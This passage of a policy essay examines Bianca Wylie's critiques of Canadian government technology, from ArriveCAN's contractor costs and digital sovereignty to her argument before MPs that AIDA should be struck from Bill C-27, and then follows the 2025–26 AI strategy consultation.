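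Wylie had also asked MPs what effect ArriveCAN had on the pandemic. The government later said, in a statement quoted in Travelpress' *Auditor General releases scathing report on ArriveCAN*, that the app's data was "integral" to the early detection of new variants. Hogan's audit did not focus on public health outcomes, so it could not confirm or refute that claim.

### Buying technology and building capacity

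The audit's findings on staffing are the most useful to Wylie. Outside workers on ArriveCAN cost an average of $1,090 a day, compared with $675 for equivalent government staff. The border agency hired contractors because it lacked people with the right skills, which was reasonable in the spring of 2020. But the emergency does not explain why the agency still depended on them in March 2023, when they accounted for 98 percent of the monthly development cost.

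Wylie had refused to tell MPs whether the app was overpriced, because she had not seen how the work was done. She objected that the government had spent so much and got so little it could reuse. She thought debates about procurement, or how governments choose and buy goods and services, overlooked the option of government building its own. Better procurement can get a government a fairer price from a supplier, but a government that builds public capacity also keeps reusable code and employees who understand the system, and can decide that it doesn't need a product at all.

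She returned to the subject in Computer Says Maybe's *Chasing Away Sidewalk Labs w/ Bianca Wylie* (2024), an interview with Alix Dunn about the difficulties of government procurement and the appeal of corporate solutions in times of austerity. In *Counterpublics*, Bui and Wylie (2024) summarized the sales pitch as "Your government can't do what's needed. Tech companies can." The pitch works because it is often partly true. A government that has cut its technical staff has to buy technology from companies, and it will remain dependent on them unless it also trains its own people.

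Hiring more programmers as public employees would not by itself have fixed ArriveCAN, because they would have worked under the same managers. The Public Health Agency set no budget or project objectives, and for more than a year it had no formal agreement with the border agency on who was responsible for what. Still, the border agency told the Privacy Commissioner that after 15 May 2023 it relied only on its own employees to support the app, so its staff could eventually handle at least the smaller amount of work that remained.

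### Which infrastructure should be public

Wylie discussed ownership more broadly in *A digital infrastructure plan*, an essay in the Winter 2026 issue of the Monitor, the magazine of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank. The issue was about digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the digital infrastructure its public life depends on. Wylie wrote that technology is "always second order to politics" and doubted that a government committed to austerity and military spending could produce a digital sovereignty worth having.

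She opposed replacing legacy systems, the old and deeply connected databases, software and telecommunications networks that governments and companies already use. Many are foreign, but she estimated, without giving a calculation, that copying them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. She compared them to highways and factories, which a country would be foolish to build twice. Governments could improve them gradually and build around them, but some dependence on other countries would remain.

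This position is less strict than her 2022 testimony, when she told MPs that delivering public services through infrastructure Canada did not own or control should be a "non-starter". The two positions are compatible if the stricter rule applies to new services, where government still has a choice, and the looser one to systems that would cost too much to replace. The essay does not explain how to separate these cases, which often overlap because a new service has to connect to an old database.

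Wylie advised against rushing to automate work with government data. Staff still copy some records by hand between systems, and laws and divided responsibilities slow the work further. She considered this slowness a good thing. She criticized the vagueness of a federal agreement with the Canadian AI company Cohere and wanted the debate to be about labour rather than support for domestic firms. She suggested that hiring data scientists might serve the public better in the long run than buying automated tools.

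Wylie thought the case for public investment was strongest for what the G20 countries call digital public infrastructure: systems for digital identity, payments and data exchange. Many services can share these systems, so government would not have to build the same functions repeatedly. They also carry a serious risk, because a digital identity that every office accepts can make it easier to track people and harder to refuse. Wylie therefore repeated her ArriveCAN condition that use must be optional and government must fund non-digital alternatives. She also called for public engagement and steady spending on maintenance.

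Wylie worried that digital sovereignty would mainly enrich a few Canadian technology firms. The law professor Michael Geist (2025) had a similar concern about subsidies, writing that companies line up for public money to make investments they "would have made anyway".

Paris Marx, a technology critic who also wrote for the Monitor's sovereignty issue, wants much more public ownership than Wylie does. In an article quoted by Pixel Envy's *Canada Should Build Public Cloud Infrastructure Rather Than Relying on U.S. Tech*, Marx argued that encouraging a private Canadian cloud was not ambitious enough and that a state-owned Crown corporation should build and run a public one. On Disconnect, Marx blamed the privatization of the internet for letting companies put profit ahead of the quality of online services, and rejected the idea that digital technology should be left to them.

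Wylie's warning about cost applies less to this plan than to replacing every old database, because a public cloud could start with new services and leave existing systems alone. It might have hosted ArriveCAN, for example, which was new in 2020. But a Crown corporation would need years of funding and skilled staff before it could compete with the American providers, and the border agency's experience suggests that the staff would be hard to find.

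## Judging AI by its use: the case against Canada's AI bill

One of Wylie's main objections to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was its breadth. Unlike ArriveCAN, an app with a single purpose, AIDA would have applied to AI across the private sector, in industries with little in common.

### What the bill would have done

The federal government tabled AIDA in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, whose other two parts dealt with consumer privacy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department responsible for industry, drafted AIDA.

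According to AI Safety Gov Tracker's *Bill C-27*, the act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems used in interprovincial and international trade, with duties covering each system from design through use. Whether a system counted as high-impact would have depended on the risk to health, safety and human rights, the severity of the possible harm, the scale of use and how far people could opt out. The act would also have created an AI and Data Commissioner within ISED.

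The bill left most of the standards to later regulations, and in March 2023 the government set out a two-year timetable for drafting them and holding hearings. Federal departments already had to follow a separate Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is a policy rather than a law.

### Harm depends on where people use AI

Wylie had been writing about the bill since October 2022. A reading list from the Centre for Free Expression includes the eighth part of her series on it, from November 2023. She set out her case at length in a July 2023 essay in the Monitor, published by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. That September she discussed the bill on Michael Geist's podcast. *Bianca Wylie on Canada's Failing AI Regulatory Process* (Geist, 2023) introduced her as "increasingly uncomfortable" with how Canada was going about it. On 7 December 2023 she testified before the House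 of Commons industry committee (House of Commons, *Minutes of Proceedings*, 2023). The committee was studying possible amendments, and she proposed to "wholesale strike AIDA from Bill C-27".

In her testimony, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #102 for Industry, Science and Technology*, she listed many settings where people use AI, including medical settings, restaurants, day cares and bus route planning. She thought it was a delusion that one law could categorize all these uses in advance.

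A hospital might use software to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. A mistake could kill someone within hours. Triage nurses are the most likely to notice if the software underrates certain symptoms. The hospital already answers to health regulators, privacy law and the courts. A useful rule might require the hospital to test the software on its own patients and let nurses overrule it.

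A transit agency might use similar techniques to redraw bus routes from fare-card records. No single output would injure anyone, but riders who pay cash don't appear in the records, so the software may recommend cutting a night bus that office cleaners need to get to work. Drivers and passengers would know who relies on that bus, so the obvious safeguard is a public hearing before the transit board votes.

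Wylie objected to sorting AI systems by level of risk because "harm is always contextual". Data that is safe with a patient's doctor can be dangerous in someone else's hands. A list of high-impact systems would probably include a hospital's software and omit a transit agency's, although someone who loses their night bus could also lose their job. AIDA took more account of context than she implied, since its test considered severity, scale and the chance to opt out. But one department would have had to apply that test to every industry, including many it knew little about.

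She proposed starting instead with the minister already responsible for each sector, such as forestry or cars. In her essay she argued that existing laws could address most current harms, including bias and poor working conditions, "if there really was interest to address them". But she told MPs that where existing law did not cover a problem, Parliament should "get specific and regulate". In a later exchange recorded by openparliament.ca, she rejected an AI commissioner and "a new regime for AI".

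### Who shaped the bill

Wylie told the committee that a "highly insular, extremely small circle of people" had created AIDA. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had pointed to about 300 consultations. Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP who opposed AIDA, said they took place after Champagne had tabled it. By Perkins's count of the minister's list, 28 were with academics and 216 were mostly with big business. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, defended the process at the same meeting and noted that the list also included privacy experts and consumer protection groups.

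Wylie wanted more than a better balance of experts. She pointed out that academics don't work in operations either and, with a facilitator's concern for whom to invite, wanted the government to hear from people in factories, health care and dentists' offices. The Assembly of First Nations also complained that the government had drafted the bill without the "consultation and cooperation" it owed First Nations. Brian Masse, an NDP member of the committee, read the complaint into the record, according to openparliament.ca.

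Turnbull replied that some witnesses approved of tabling a framework first and then consulting widely on amendments. Consulting at that stage can improve a bill's details, but the government has already decided to have an AI law, and Wylie wanted to reopen that decision. Champagne promised a wide range of amendments in September 2023, but his department had not yet drafted them, Geist reported. Wylie called this "legislating on the fly".

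She had also asked MPs to say who had created the sense of urgency around the bill. Turnbull answered that it came from recommendations by the minister's AI advisory committee, which consisted of industry experts. He offered this as background, but it is good evidence for her account.

In her essay, Wylie blamed ISED's mandate to promote the industry that AIDA would regulate. ISED had argued that the AI industry needed the bill so it could stop worrying about future rules that might "unfairly stigmatize their field of work". Wylie concluded that AIDA's purpose was to make AI normal in every sector, whatever limits it placed on extreme uses. "Canadians have not agreed to this," she wrote, demanding consent as she had at Quayside. She also thought that an industry department could not properly weigh how automation affects culture, work and personal relationships.

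Others shared her concern about the department. A *Joint letter of concern* to the minister asked him to remove AIDA from the bill and objected to leaving AI regulation entirely to ISED. Openparliament.ca records a milder proposal from Sam Andrey of The Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, who urged MPs to make the regulator more independent, perhaps by having Parliament appoint it. This would have dealt with much of the conflict of interest while saving the bill. But Wylie told Perkins, "You can't start the 'how' before you get your 'why' clear," and a more independent regulator would not have settled what the law was for.

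### What existing laws would miss

Ashley Casovan, of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, had led the first version of the federal directive on automated decisions. She agreed with Wylie that sector laws should adapt to AI and that the government had handled consultation badly. But she told MPs that sector laws would not cover many systems and settings. Transport regulators would clearly oversee a driverless car, but an AI system in health care might raise questions of both patient safety and consumer protection. She wanted "one point of accountability", with AIDA as a framework on which sector rules could build.

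The hospital example supports her. A health regulator could stop the hospital from using the triage software. But the software's supplier may sell the same underlying model to insurers and schools, and the regulator would have no authority over those customers and perhaps none over the supplier. In the next Parliament, an MP asked Mark Schaan, a senior official in the industry department, whether the government could immediately suspend a dangerous AI system. Schaan replied that it depended on the harm and the sector, because many laws affect digital activities (openparliament.ca). His answer supports Wylie's claim that relevant laws exist, but it also suggests that nobody has a general power to act when a problem crosses sectors.

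Wylie's own comparison of AI to asbestos raises a further difficulty. She said that AI can be in things without people knowing it is there, whereas after a car accident everyone knows where to go. A patient who doesn't know that software ranked her has no reason to complain to a health regulator, even one she knows well. A general duty to tell people when AI affects a decision about them would help in every sector. The federal directive already requires departments to provide such notice and a way to challenge the decision when they automate decisions. Wylie's case against a single regime for AI is strong, but it doesn't rule out a short law on disclosure.

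Alexandre Shee, an executive at an AI company and an adviser on the future of work, wanted Parliament to amend AIDA heavily and pass it. According to the House of Commons transcript, he told the committee that collecting, labelling and preparing data makes up 80 percent of the work in AI, and that the bill ignored it. He cited a Wired report about a 15-year-old in Pakistan who spent five or six hours completing an hour of paid labelling work, for two dollars. Shee called the current situation "a wild west" and wanted companies to disclose how they obtained their data and whether forced or child labour was involved.

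No hospital regulator or transport minister in Canada would look into that, so Shee had found a gap in the sector approach. But he modelled the disclosure rule on Bill S-211, a recently passed Canadian law on forced and child labour in supply chains. Extending that law to data work would be close to what Wylie recommended, and would not need AIDA.

Some of Wylie's allies still wanted an AI law. Ana Brandusescu, a McGill University researcher who testified beside her, also wanted AIDA out of the bill, but she called for several departments to write a new version together that would cover government as well as business and protect workers.

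**The cost of waiting**

In Policy Options, Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued against starting over. She accepted that AIDA lacked detail, but pointed out that Canada already regulates competition and securities through general laws, leaving much of the detail to regulations and guidelines that officials can update. She thought Parliament could pass an imperfect framework and require a review every two to five years. Each year without rules, she warned, would let powerful companies set the terms and make their position harder to undo. Casovan also thought Canada was moving "way too slowly".

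Geist had sided with Wylie on this in April 2023. He wanted the government to start over because the bill left nearly all the hard work to regulations that would take years. Wylie went further and told MPs that if AIDA became law the next day, "nothing substantial would happen".

For the first two years she would probably have been right. If Parliament had passed AIDA at the end of 2023, regulations would have followed at the end of 2025 at the earliest, according to the government's own timetable. But by late 2026, Canada would probably have had some binding rules and a regulator with a little experience. Giving that up made sense only if the government used the time to do the groundwork Wylie described.

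### Two claims from 2023

To support her case, Wylie wrote in her essay that much of what AI did was pattern matching and that the technology was "broadly, mundane", although its effects on society were not. She also told the committee that the industry had not proved its business model, and that MPs should ask where the start-ups would be "in two years".

"Mundane" is no longer a good description of what AI can do. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. The contest is for secondary-school students and requires full written proofs. AI has since solved open research problems in mathematics. People can still call the method statistics, as Wylie did, but that term is a poor guide to what the resulting system can do. Many everyday uses, such as sorting job applications,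 remain as ordinary as she said.

The business has also grown far beyond what her remark suggested. The leading developers now bring in billions of dollars a year in revenue, so customers want the product. Steady profit is less certain, because computing power is expensive. Developers rent much of it from large cloud companies, which fits another of Wylie's points, that AI start-ups depend heavily on infrastructure they don't own.

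Her central argument survives both changes. A hospital and a transit agency need different rules however clever the software is and whoever makes money from it, and later improvements in AI did not give a say to the people who had none in AIDA in 2022. Her confidence in existing laws is harder to maintain. It was reasonable to leave a mundane technology to the regulators of each sector. But the developer of a very capable general model makes many of the important decisions before any hospital or bank buys it, and no sector's minister oversees them. The case for some law aimed at developers is therefore stronger than it was in 2023. The industry's growth also makes Quaid's warning about delay more serious, since large companies are harder to regulate than struggling ones.

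### After the bill

AIDA never came to a final vote. In December 2024, the NDP proposed separating the privacy and AI parts of Bill C-27 so that MPs could examine each properly (openparliament.ca, 2024). The parliamentary session ended the following month with the bill still in committee, and it lapsed (openparliament.ca, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, 2022). Wylie had asked MPs to remove AIDA from the bill, but it was still included when the bill lapsed.

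The government's next attempt began with a strategy instead of a bill. In September 2025, Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said the country should not wait and promised a new strategy by the end of the year, according to Canadian Press' *Ottawa planning 'refreshed' AI strategy, data protection bill* (2025). He appointed a task force from industry, academia and civil society, which ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* describes as part of a "30-day national sprint". The public could respond from 1 to 31 October.

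According to a Government of Canada report, the consultation's questions included how to speed up the safe adoption of AI, how to help Canadian AI companies grow, and how to build public trust. All of these questions took wider adoption as the goal. Wylie had made the same complaint about AIDA, that the government was asking how before it had asked why.

On 6 November, 41 organizations and 123 individuals rejected the process in an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* (2025). They asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey, whose questions they considered leading. They also recalled the "similarly flawed consultation" on AIDA. Wylie did not sign the letter, but it links to one of her essays, which suggests that its writers knew her work.

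The critics then organized the People's Consultation on AI, which opened in January 2026 and took submissions until 15 March. BCCLA's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI Today* says the consultation accepted anything from notes of a neighbourhood discussion to expert analysis, and offered guides for people who wanted to run their own sessions. The organizers asked "whether–and how" Canada should adopt AI, putting Wylie's question of whether to adopt it first. The statement quotes many supporters, but not Wylie.

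Solomon defended the official process on 5 February before the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. He said he had personally read the reports of all 28 task force members. The government had used AI to help analyze about 11,300 public responses in eight days, a job he estimated would otherwise have taken eight to ten months. He added that the AI summaries did not determine the outcome and that the government had posted the responses for anyone to read. Publishing them was a safeguard because critics could check the summaries against the originals, but it did not address the short deadline or the choice of questions.

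The hurry turned out to be unnecessary, since the strategy did not appear until 4 June 2026, four months after the extended deadline that the letter had requested. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, respondents had asked for measures including risk-based regulation and liability laws. But *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported, based on interviews with experts, that the strategy proposed no new rules on how companies and individuals should use AI. The strategy promised privacy and online safety laws, which the government had not yet tabled, to protect people from deepfakes and from companies that use personal data to set individual prices.

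Canada still had no general AI law, and Wylie had not wanted one. She had wanted ministers to work through the problems sector by sector, but the government was relying mainly on privacy law. In 2023 she had told MPs that privacy law was an earlier case of the same mistake, because it treated privacy as separate from the places where people use data.
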